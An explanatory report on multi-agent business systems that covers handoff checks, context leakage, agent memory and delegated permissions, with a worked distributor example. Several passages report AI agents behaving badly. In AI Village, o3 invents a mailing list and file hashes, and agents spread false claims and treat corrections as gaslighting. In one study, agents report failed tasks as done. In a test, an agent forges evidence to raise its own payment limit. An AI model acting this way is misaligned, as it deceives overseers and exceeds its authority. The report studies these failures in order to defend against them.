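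Checking agents' decisions against a user's requirements prevents more errors than passing those requirements in structured fields. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 48 synthetic tasks in which an orchestrator passed a user's requirements to other agents. With free text, 62.5% of the final decisions broke a requirement. With structured fields and no check, 56.2% did, which is three fewer tasks. The researchers then had the orchestrator write each requirement as a rule that ordinary code could test. The code tested the decision, allowed one repair and blocked any decision that still failed, which reduced the share that broke a requirement to 14.6%.

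Most of that improvement came from declining to act, which the system did in 35.4% of the tasks. Correct decisions rose only from 43.8% to 47.9%. This is often still useful to a company, because a clerk can handle a stopped order more easily than a wrong delivery. The check used 22% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes and providers charge for) than the unchecked fields. Using a second language model as the checker took 52% more tokens and left 18.8% of decisions in violation.

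The result doesn't hold for every model. With gpt-oss-20b, unchecked fields led to violations in only 2.8% of tasks, compared with 11.1% for a digitally signed version of the code check. The check depends on receiving correct rules, and a model had to extract those rules from the request. When the researchers supplied correct rules to Qwen3-8B, no decision broke a requirement.

### A valid form with a false value

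Suppose the sales agent misreads the email and fills in 40 as the quantity, "unit" as the unit and $800 as the total. Every field has a permitted value, and 40 × $20 is $800. To catch the error, the program has to compare the form with something outside it, such as the customer's original purchase order.

An outdated copy of a value can cause the same problem. If the supplier cut the case size from 12 units to 10 last week and the sales database still has 12, the handoff lists 480 units and $9,600, and its arithmetic is consistent. The correct figures are 400 units and $8,000. The stock agent should therefore take the case size from the system of record for products, and the handoff should state where each copied value came from and when.

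Agents are poor at noticing values that are plausible but wrong. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one at 167 points in nine e-commerce workflows. Ten recent models completed 72–83% of the tasks with the correct value but only 28–40% with the wrong one. They noticed the problem and tried to address it in 21–34% of cases. When a visible failure replaced the correct value, they completed 51–56% of the tasks. An agent that doesn't know the unit should therefore leave the field empty instead of guessing.

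Calling the original tool again would have returned the correct value, which made the test easier. Zhang and colleagues also defined stale values as a type of error but left them out of the test, because an agent can't recognise one without evidence that includes dates.

### Shared vocabularies and maps between systems

A company can also write down how its systems' terms relate, so that agents don't have to work it out for each task. A data catalogue lists the tables and fields in each system, usually with their owners and descriptions. A shared vocabulary, which vendors often call a semantic layer, adds approved definitions and formulas, such as a rule for which orders count as revenue. A knowledge graph stores things and the links between them. It could record that C-2041 in sales and 88310 in billing are the same customer, and that a case of P-118 contains 12 units. An ontology defines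 which kinds of things and links such a graph may contain.

An agent that needs to reserve "40 cases" can look up the product, follow the link to its case size and convert the quantity. Each system needs only one map to the shared terms, so ten systems need ten maps instead of the 45 pairwise connections calculated earlier. The departments still have to agree on the shared terms.

The evidence that written definitions help is fairly good. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail database. The models answered 45.5–50.5% correctly when they had only the names and structure of the tables. Adding a hand-written document of about 4,000 characters that explained the measures and ambiguous terms raised this to 67.7–68.7%. Both authors work for Cube, which sells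 semantic layers, but they published their data and code.

They also summarise a 2026 test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which a semantic layer turned the model's request into a database query using the approved definitions. GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 100%. Failures with the semantic layer were usually refusals, whereas without it the model confidently gave wrong numbers. For knowledge graphs, they cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4's accuracy on an insurance database rose from 16.7% to 54.2% when the model queried it through an ontology. *AgentOnto* (2026) also reports better accuracy with an ontology on two public data sources.

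The gains vary widely with the database and the starting score. These studies tested models that answered questions from data, not agents that handed tasks to each other, so they don't show how many errors a shared vocabulary would prevent between sales and stock systems.

Building the map automatically is less reliable. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) tested software that infers which fields link one table to another. On loosely structured databases, only 40% of the links it proposed were correct, and it found 17.3% of the true links. It did much better on public test databases with a clearer structure, but a company with old, separate systems is more likely to have loosely structured ones. Someone who knows the data should approve the links before agents use them to change records.

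### When one principal's data reaches another

Suppose two rival grocers use the distributor's ordering assistant, which acts on behalf of its customers. If one context contains both grocers' orders, the assistant may mention one grocer's discount to the other. This is context leakage, in which one principal's data appears in another's context or output, and it can happen without an attacker. Reid and colleagues attribute it partly to training, because developers train most models to converse with one user and not to track who may know what.

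The best-known measurement is in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-4 to write 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem, and make clear that this person must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person and a fifth then join. The researchers asked the model under test to summarise the meeting for all five people and told it to protect privacy. They ran each test ten times and searched the summaries for the exact words of the secret and the public information.

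| Model | Revealed the secret | Left out the public information | Did at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| InstructGPT | 9% | 64% | 68% |
| Mixtral | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35% | 73% | 92% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 77% | 87% |

The often-quoted leakage rate of about 40% is GPT-4's. GPT-4 revealed the secret in at least one of ten runs for 80% of the transcripts, and telling it to reason step by step did not help. InstructGPT leaked least, but it also left out the public information in 64% of its summaries. These models are old, the sample is small, and the study's search for exact words misses paraphrases. The study also tested a single model reading a transcript, not a handoff between agents.

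Newer results suggest that leakage depends heavily on whether a clear restriction reaches the model. Wang and colleagues put a sensitive fact in a handoff and had another agent write for an audience that should not see it. Without a restriction, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in all 48 outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 37. With an explicit restriction, GPT-5-mini revealed it in two and DeepSeek-R1-32B in one. In a separate test that used the vague phrase "use discretion", they leaked in 35 and 24 of 48 outputs, respectively. A stronger model that read the original conversation leaked once in 48 outputs, so the 2023 rates are probably too high for today's best models when the restriction is clear.

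*MuPPET* (2026) found substantially more leakage in conversations with several parties than in one-to-one conversations. Existing defences helped only partly and made the agents less useful. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites the MAGPIE study, which found leakage of up to 56% in negotiations, even though the agents were instructed not to disclose. The paper also cites work on answers that are harmless separately but revealing together. For example, one agent might say that a grocer's deliveries have stopped and another that its account is under review, which together suggest that the grocer can't pay.

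### Enough context, but not too much

The most dependable way to stop an agent from revealing a value is to withhold it from the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and principal, so the assistant would start a new context for each grocer and load only that grocer's records. This doesn't help when a task needs data from both grocers.

In that case, the agent can receive a placeholder such as `[DISCOUNT_A]` instead of "15%" and write its reply around it. A separate program inserts the number only if the recipient is allowed to see it. The agent can't leak the number, but it also can't judge whether the discount is too generous. Reid and colleagues describe another method, in which the agent writes a short program to process the data. A controlled interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any transfer to an unauthorised recipient.

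A handoff can also state who may see each fact. When Wang and colleagues added a correct list of permitted audiences, leaks fell to 0 of 48 cases for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and to 4 of 48 for Qwen3-32B. When they reversed the lists but kept the format valid, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 cases. Deleting known sensitive phrases removed the exact words, but an automated judge still found the substance of the secret in 11–14% of outputs.

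A shared vocabulary doesn't control access either. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) gave a model exact business definitions but no access rules. The model had no way to know which rows a user was allowed to see, and its queries broke those limits for 35–47% of questions. Adding the rules and checking each query before it ran reduced the violations to zero, but used about five times as many tokens as giving the model only the table structure. The same checks also scored the results, which made zero violations likely. The finding still supports enforcing access in code, because in a harder test the enforced rules held for all four models, while the models sometimes misjudged when to refuse a question or ask for clarification.

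If an agent receives too little information, it may guess the rest, which is the first problem again. The distributor's shipping agent needs the address, the date and the number of cases, but not the price or the customer's payment history. If billing has put the account on hold, the shipping agent needs to be told "do not dispatch", but not why. An agent that needs more can ask for a field by name, which delays the order but lets a program check the request before releasing the data.

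## How agents learn from past work, and how false lessons persist

Agents normally lose the context from a handoff when the task ends. If the stock agent has to ask for a missing unit today, the sales agent may leave the unit out again tomorrow unless the correction is kept for later tasks.

People use "learning" for three processes. Retraining changes the language model's numerical weights. It can affect everything the model does, and it leaves no entry that someone could later open and delete. An agent can also learn while its model stays the same, if the software around it saves records or written lessons and adds them to the context of later tasks. Finally, an agent can adapt to another agent during a task. After the stock agent returns INPUT_REQUIRED twice, the sales agent may start including the unit in its remaining requests, but this change lasts only until the conversation ends.

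Stored lessons matter most when agents work across separate business systems, because one agent can read what another has written. A mistake stored as a lesson can also outlast the task that produced it.

### The memory cycle

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe the memory software that IBM uses in its agent products. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a simpler design, developed largely at Google. For the order in which the stock agent reserved 40 units instead of 480, the cycle might run like this:

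1. Record the outcome. The software saves the sales agent's messages, tool calls and results, and later the warehouse's report that the lorry was nearly empty.
2. Judge it. IBM's researchers used a test program that knew whether each task had succeeded. In ReasoningBank, a language model reads the record and decides without seeing a correct answer.
3. Extract a lesson. A language model writes something like "State the unit when requesting stock." IBM's software extracts one to three lessons per task.
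4. Store it. IBM's software merges lessons that give the same advice into one guideline and counts how many lessons support it. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson.
5. Retrieve it. ReasoningBank looks for past tasks that resemble the new one. IBM's software can also include every guideline with at least three supporting lessons.
6. Revise or delete it. ReasoningBank only adds lessons, and IBM's software can't recognise that a guideline is outdated or harmful. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which describes lessons shared between users, lets a model remove an entry when new experience proves it wrong.

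### What agents gain from experience

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on simulated websites, including an online shop, its administration pages and a forum. The agent worked through the tasks in order, and nobody told it which ones it had completed correctly. Stored lessons raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures.

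IBM's researchers tested agents in a simulation of nine applications, such as email, payments and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 tasks without memory and 89.3% with a memory containing all 191 guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with its full set of guidelines, but reached 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. Compressing the memory into twelve rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by only 2.9 points, because it removed lessons that had come up only once.

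There is less evidence from business tasks. On 40 simulated retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 51.7% without IBM's memory and 55.8% with it, a difference the researchers treat as noise. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that saved notes raised success by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, a program for running a company's accounts and stock, and by 3.4 points on ServiceNow, which handles support requests. The agent went through each set of tasks once in a fixed order, so a different order might change the gains.

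Jayaram and colleagues also give an example from a live IBM product. An assistant tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt to an accepted format, and called the submission tool twice. When another employee made a claim, the assistant retrieved the lesson from that attempt, converted the receipt first and submitted the claim once. The lesson was useful because a repeated call could create a duplicate claim, but this is only one example.

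Most evidence on memory shared between agents comes from tasks other than business operations. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their experience answered 62% of questions correctly after 50 questions each. A single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate, so sharing made learning faster but didn't reduce the total experience required. *Learning to Share* (2026) found gains of 5.6 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 for GPT-5.1 when parallel teams could reuse each other's intermediate results. None of these experiments tested whether a sales agent can learn from a stock agent's failures over months of real orders.

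### Lessons that are wrong or too broad

All three tasks in the failed order returned COMPLETED. A judge that read only those statuses would save the bare "40" as a success, and the sales agent might copy it next time.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of storing bad outcomes. One of their agents started with 100 stored examples and wrote code to answer questions from hospital records.

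| What the agent added to its memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% |
| Every outcome | 13.0% |
| Outcomes that a language model approved | 31.4% |
| Outcomes that matched the correct answer | 38.9% |

When Xiong and colleagues had a driving agent store work that a language model had approved, its success rate fell to 37.0%, from 40.5% with the original examples. Storing only correct outcomes raised it to 50.9%. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Ouyang and colleagues found that bad judgements affected their system, ReasoningBank, less. Their judge was right 72.7% of the time in the shop, and simulated judges with 70–90% accuracy gave similar results. This may be because ReasoningBank stores general advice, whereas Xiong and colleagues gave their agents whole past answers, which the agents tended to copy.

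A lesson can be wrong even if many tasks support it. In IBM's tests, one such guideline told the agent to keep loading pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. A person had to rewrite the guideline.

Other lessons are correct in only one system. "Convert cases to units before passing on an order" is good advice for requests to the stock agent. But if the sales agent also converts orders for the shipping agent, which counts in cases, it will book transport for 480 cases instead of 40. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, an older memory method that stored successful routines reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on tasks that spanned several websites from 10.3% to 3.4%. There were so few of these tasks that the drop amounts to about two.

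Rewriting a lesson can also remove the conditions under which it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round. When each update covered the whole set, accuracy stayed at 100%. This differs from the forgetting that retraining can cause, because neither the tasks nor the model's weights changed. The rewriting had merged unrelated puzzles and made rules too general.

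Newer models that managed their own memory also improved at first and then got worse. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory. Companies should therefore keep the original records and rewrite lessons less often.

### When the rule changes

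A lesson can be correct when an agent learns it and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored participants in a field named `attendees`, and the other used `guests`. An agent completed a task on one version and then a similar task on the other, without being told about the change. The second version of the calendar accepted a request with the old field name but ignored that field and saved the event with no participants.

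When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, six models succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience in 26–49%. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. In a related test, success fell as experience increased, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

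The researchers tried several remedies. A version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. The other remedies depended on the documentation:

| Instruction added to the request | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

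Success fell to 29% when the instruction to check the documentation appeared in the agent's standing instructions instead of in the request. Reading back the result took more than twice as many model calls as a normal task with valid experience.

These services were small, and the researchers deliberately made the changes silent. A service that rejected unknown fields would produce an error. But similar conflicts exist in real software. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

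Reading back wouldn't catch every outdated lesson. If the sales agent still remembers a case size of 12 units after the supplier has cut it to 10, it will ask for 480 units, read the reservation back and find the 480 it intended.

### Copies that look like evidence

An agent may also find its own earlier output and treat it as confirmation. Suppose the sales agent guesses that Harbour Foods has moved and writes the new address to a shared memory. The shipping agent copies the address into a delivery note, and the billing agent copies it from the note. The sales agent later finds three entries that agree, all based on its own guess.

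In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a memory in fictional scenarios. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. If a false claim had entered the memory without a competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim 97–99% of the time.

Filtering the entries helped, but rules that required two independent sources admitted only 5–13% of true claims, along with 12–31% of false ones. A rule that admitted recent, uncontradicted claims from sources marked as authoritative reduced false answers to 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for other rules that left the agent able to answer. This rule relied on accurate labels, so false paraphrases marked as authoritative could get through.

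Deleting a false lesson may not remove it for good. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a faulty rule affects how an agent works, and the agent can later derive the same rule again from records of that work. They tested agents that kept the records but wrote fresh lessons for each task and then discarded them. In a simulated shop, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 46.3% of tasks when it discarded its lessons and 34.0% when it kept them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 54.0% and 47.3%. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers found only an association between older and newer faulty rules. IBM's agents, however, benefited from keeping lessons, perhaps because the lessons were extracted in one batch and not continually revised.

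*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) also found that errors persisted mainly through memory updates. Correcting the memory worked better than correcting only the follow-up questions that the error had affected, and correcting both nearly eliminated the problem.

### The contact list in AI Village

In mid-2025, agents in AI Village searched for a mailing list that one of them had invented, which showed how a false memory can spread among agents. Each agent had its own computer and memory. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, the agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3, which had already invented a budget and a phone, made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet ended up with an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title.

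Four agents (o3, Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) spent four days searching for a contact list that had never existed, even though people repeatedly corrected them. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and found addresses for the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list. The event went ahead, and 23 people came.

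AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 reported hashes, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. It also quotes a message from Adam, who oversaw the agents, about sign-ups they believed they had lost. Adam thought one agent had hallucinated the sign-ups "and then you all recorded it to your memory." The timeline first mentions the contact list on day 63 and dates Adam's message to day 73, so the false memory may have lasted longer than the four-day search. A Claude model wrote the timeline's summary, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain errors.

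Earlier in the project, o3 had proposed paying for a venue with a shared credit card that didn't exist. AI Digest records that the agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales after Adam corrected them. The mailing list also began as a claim by o3, but a second agent, Sonnet, then created a file that seemed to support it, with a plausible name and an exact number. The file was empty, which should have counted against the list, but the agents probably took this to mean that the contents were missing. The file may not be the only reason the two cases ended differently, since nobody reran the experiment without it.

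The agents' memories also made the claim harder to correct. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Village agents regularly save what they consider important to a memory file and condense it when it grows too long. This process is more likely to keep conclusions than doubts, so "We can't find the list, and it may not exist" might become "Find the 93-person list".

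Using models from three companies didn't prevent the error, because they all read the same chat and files. AI Digest found that the Claude models hallucinated far less than o3, but that the other agents tended to accept claims and write them into their memories. Gemini sometimes followed the Claude models and sometimes o3. A different model can't provide independent evidence if it has only read what the other agents wrote, even when there is no pressure to conform.

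Shared beliefs in the Village also drifted. In one case Kozobarich describes, agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The charity politely declined, but the agents recorded its reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. In another incident, agents searched for a document they had hallucinated. Their logs were evidence that they had searched for it, not that it existed, and when a human corrected them, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting.

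### Provenance, expiry and checks

A company can store a lesson with enough information to check it later. For the missing unit, the distributor might save:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | State the unit in every stock request |
| Applies to | Requests to the stock agent |
| Source | Order 7731 and the warehouse's count |
| Judged by | Warehouse staff |
| Check again | When the stock agent's tools change, or after six months |

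*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' work, recommends recording a memory's source, its period of validity, any conflicts and its later influence. In the Village, such a record could have shown that all four agents' memories of the list came from o3, and helped someone find and remove every copy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that systems with shared memory often don't specify how to revoke an entry or stop it from spreading.

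A record of each memory's source, or provenance, helps in tracing and repairing mistakes, but it adds cost and is easy to lose. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) reports that recording sources raised the estimated cost of extraction by 22.4% and did not clearly improve the answers. IBM's software at one time discarded the number of lessons behind each guideline during merging. The developers later added a test to prevent this.

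An expiry date can limit how long an outdated lesson remains in use, but labelling the lesson may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues recorded the service's version in a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points. A program should therefore withhold an expired lesson until it has been checked. The expiry period should run from the last successful check. If it ran from the last mention, every search for the 93-person list would have made the memory look more recent.

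The strongest check is to consult the system of record. In the Village, this was the sign-up form. Two days before the event, Opus opened the form and found eight real sign-ups. A program could also have opened the supposed mailing list, found no entries and refused to store the claim that it contained 93.

For the same reason, a lesson should say where to look up a value such as the case size instead of stating the value. The instructions in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* similarly forbid storing users' names, addresses or dates in shared lessons, and give current instructions and tool results priority over past experience. These rules don't help if the database itself is wrong, or if a lesson concerns something no database records, such as a customer's habit of changing orders at the last minute. Someone who knows the customer would have to review that lesson.

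## How permission passes from one system to another

A remembered lesson may help an agent get a refund paid, but it doesn't entitle anyone to one. To decide whether to act on a request, a system first establishes who is making it (authentication), then whether that person or program may do what it asks (authorisation). In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) describes the authorisation question for agents as whether this agent may take this action, for this person, at this time.

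Programs usually prove their permission with an access token, a piece of data that a login service issues and the program attaches to each request. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person.

### One refund, three kinds of credential

Suppose one of the 40 cases in order 7731 arrives crushed. A customer support employee asks the distributor's new support agent to refund the customer. A case costs $240 (12 × $20), and the employee may approve refunds of up to $500. The support agent hands the task to the billing agent, which changes the billing database. The distributor could handle permission in three ways.

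With a shared service account, both agents log in under one name that several programs use. That account can refund up to $10,000 because it also handles cancelled orders. The support agent doesn't pass on the employee's name unless it mentions it in the text of its message. Eon's remote agent lacked the user's identity for a similar reason. If the refund is wrong, the log lists only the shared account.

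The support agent could instead forward the employee's own token. The billing database then treats the request as the employee's and can enforce the $500 limit. But both agents also receive all the employee's other rights, such as the right to change customers' addresses. *RFC 8693*, the standard for exchanging tokens, calls this impersonation because the system can't distinguish the agent from the person. South warns that the log then records the agent's action as the employee's.

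The third method is delegation with an exchanged token. The support agent sends the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, two credentials: the employee's token and its own. It also states which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there. The server checks both credentials against the company's rules and issues a new token, which might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "distributor-login",
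  "aud": "billing-agent",
  "sub": "employee-214",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order": "7731", "max_usd": 240 }
  ],
  "exp": "(60 seconds after issue)"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the employee, and `act` identifies the agent acting for the employee. The `aud` field limits the token to the billing agent, so the billing agent must exchange it for a second token before it can reach the database. In the second token, `act` identifies the billing agent, with the support agent nested inside as an earlier actor.

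| Request | Shared service account | Employee's own token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to support agent | Employee, $500 | Employee, $500 | Employee, $500 |
| Support agent to billing agent | Shared account, $10,000 | Employee, $500 and all other rights | Employee and support agent, $240 on order 7731 |
| Billing agent to database | Shared account, $10,000 | Employee, $500 and all other rights | Employee and billing agent, $240 on order 7731 |

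The exchanged token is the best of the three for this refund, but the standard doesn't guarantee that it will carry narrower rights than the original. An authorisation server may issue a token with the same rights, or one that leaves out the agent. Jones and colleagues also treat earlier actors as information only, so the database must base its decision on the employee, the current actor and the token's other main fields, and ignore the nested support agent. If the distributor wants to refuse refunds that began with its public chatbot, the authorisation server has to apply that rule when it issues the token. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly notes that recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the authority of anyone in it.

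South describes token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits as an alternative for agents that can't wait for a central server. They let an agent make a copy of its own token with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. This saves time but makes the copies harder to revoke.

None of these methods works well for agents that serve a team. If a manager with a $5,000 limit and a trainee with a $50 limit share a chat with the support agent, it's unclear which limit applies to a refund they have both discussed. As of October 2025, South knew of no popular protocol for shared agents.

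### The confused deputy

Now suppose a warehouse trainee with no right to approve refunds asks for the same $240, and the agents use the shared service account. The support agent confirms that the trainee is an employee, the billing agent confirms that the request comes from the support agent, and the database confirms that the shared account may issue refunds. The distributor then pays a refund that nobody with authority approved.

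The billing agent is a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request the requester had no right to make. The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents built on them especially susceptible, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. An outsider who manipulates the support agent could exploit the same weakness. Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it.

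A deputy often has good reason to do something the requester can't. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the example of a payment gateway, which moves a customer's money even though the customer has no access to the banking system. The paper's test is whether the person who started the chain had the right to cause the final action, not whether that person could have performed it directly. If *C*₀ is the set of actions the first person may cause, and *C*ₙ is the set allowed after *n* handoffs, the rule is:

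*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀

Each set of permissions must fit inside the one before it. The support employee's set includes refunds up to $500, so permission for a $240 refund on one order fits. The trainee's set includes no refunds, so no later agent can gain permission to issue one on the trainee's behalf.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) showed how a chain can break this rule even when its individual links look sound. They built a medical reimbursement system on A2A, in which a request passed from a client through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent. Each agent signed its own requests, which carried protected evidence of the original authorisation. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders, altered amounts and replayed requests. The fifteenth attack added the right to approve a reimbursement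 to the hospital's permissions. It passed an isolated test of the delegation path because that test checked only the order of the agents and the final destination.

In a separate test, the hospital agent itself raised the maximum payment from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, produced false evidence to match, and signed the request with its own genuine key. The request passed the checks on the sender, the evidence and the path. The hospital agent could produce the evidence because the agents protected it with one shared secret key, so anyone who could verify the evidence could also rewrite it. The researchers altered the requests deliberately, so the test shows what such checks can miss but doesn't measure how often agents exceed their limits.

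One remedy is to have each agent sign what it delegates and compare every new limit with the previous one. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes such a design, which treats a request for wider authority as malformed and accepts a chain only if every link and the original grant are valid at the same moment. This design would reject a limit of EUR 9,000 because it exceeds the signed limit of EUR 120. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing authority at each step and tying it to one task, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

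### Harmless permissions that combine

Even when each agent's permissions are narrow, the combination may be dangerous. The support agent needs to update bank details when customers change banks, and the billing agent needs to send refunds to the account on file. Changing the details moves no money, and paying the account on file seems safe. But if the support agent enters the wrong account and then requests a refund, the $240 goes to a stranger. Two cooperating agents can undo the separation of duties that protects a company's accounts from fraud.

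*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Its proof uses three capabilities: A, B, and a forbidden action that requires both. An agent with only A can't perform the action, and neither can an agent with only B, but the two together can. A company therefore can't establish that a group of agents is safe by reviewing each agent alone. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs also misses the danger, because it can't show that the action needs A and B together.

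*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent unable to read sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's request to read it. For example, a review of who can open a payroll file would miss an agent that can only approve access to it.

The distributor would therefore need a rule about the combination, such as holding any refund to an account that changed in the past fourteen days until a person confirms it. The billing system has to know about the earlier change to apply this rule. According to *Bounded Agents*, standard token exchange doesn't provide authorisation that depends on what an agent has already done.

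### Taking permission back

Suppose the supplier recalls product P-118, and the employee asks the support agent to refund 300 customers, which takes two hours. Forty minutes in, the distributor suspends the employee. The billing agent may keep issuing refunds, because exchanging one token for another doesn't closely link the two. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but their standard leaves it to each implementation.

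If the billing agent's token lasts for the whole job, the refunds could continue for another eighty minutes. If it lasts for one minute, the agent must keep requesting new tokens, and the authorisation server can refuse the next request. South also suggests limiting the number of operations. A fast agent can do a lot in a minute, but a token good for 20 refunds limits the damage even if the revocation arrives late. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can notify connected systems of a revocation almost immediately, but only if they support it. Reid and colleagues add that a change in permission must interrupt agents during a task, since a check at the start can't catch it.

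To finish sooner, the support agent might start six sub-agents and give each one 50 customers. If someone then stops the support agent, the sub-agents may keep issuing refunds unsupervised, using their own valid tokens. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator signal the agents it started to shut down when it does, and that sub-agents have limits on how long they can run and how many can run at once. The time limit is important because an orchestrator that crashes may not send the shutdown signal.

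Permanently retiring an agent takes more than cancelling its tokens. South recommends deleting its identity from the company's central directory, notifying every connected system, removing the agent from their access lists, and transferring or closing anything it owned. Otherwise, an old registration may let the agent back in.

### The Drift and PocketOS incidents

Two well-documented incidents show how much a company can lose through a token with broad access, but neither shows an error passing from one agent to another.

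Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored access tokens for the other systems that customers had connected to it, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer and support records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

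Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was one of them. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its access tokens in that text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. One stolen token had exposed others because people paste credentials into support requests.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. Customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to revoke those themselves. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity there. Records stopped passing between Salesforce and Salesloft, so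 Salesloft's agent for summarising deals had to work from the last copy it had received.

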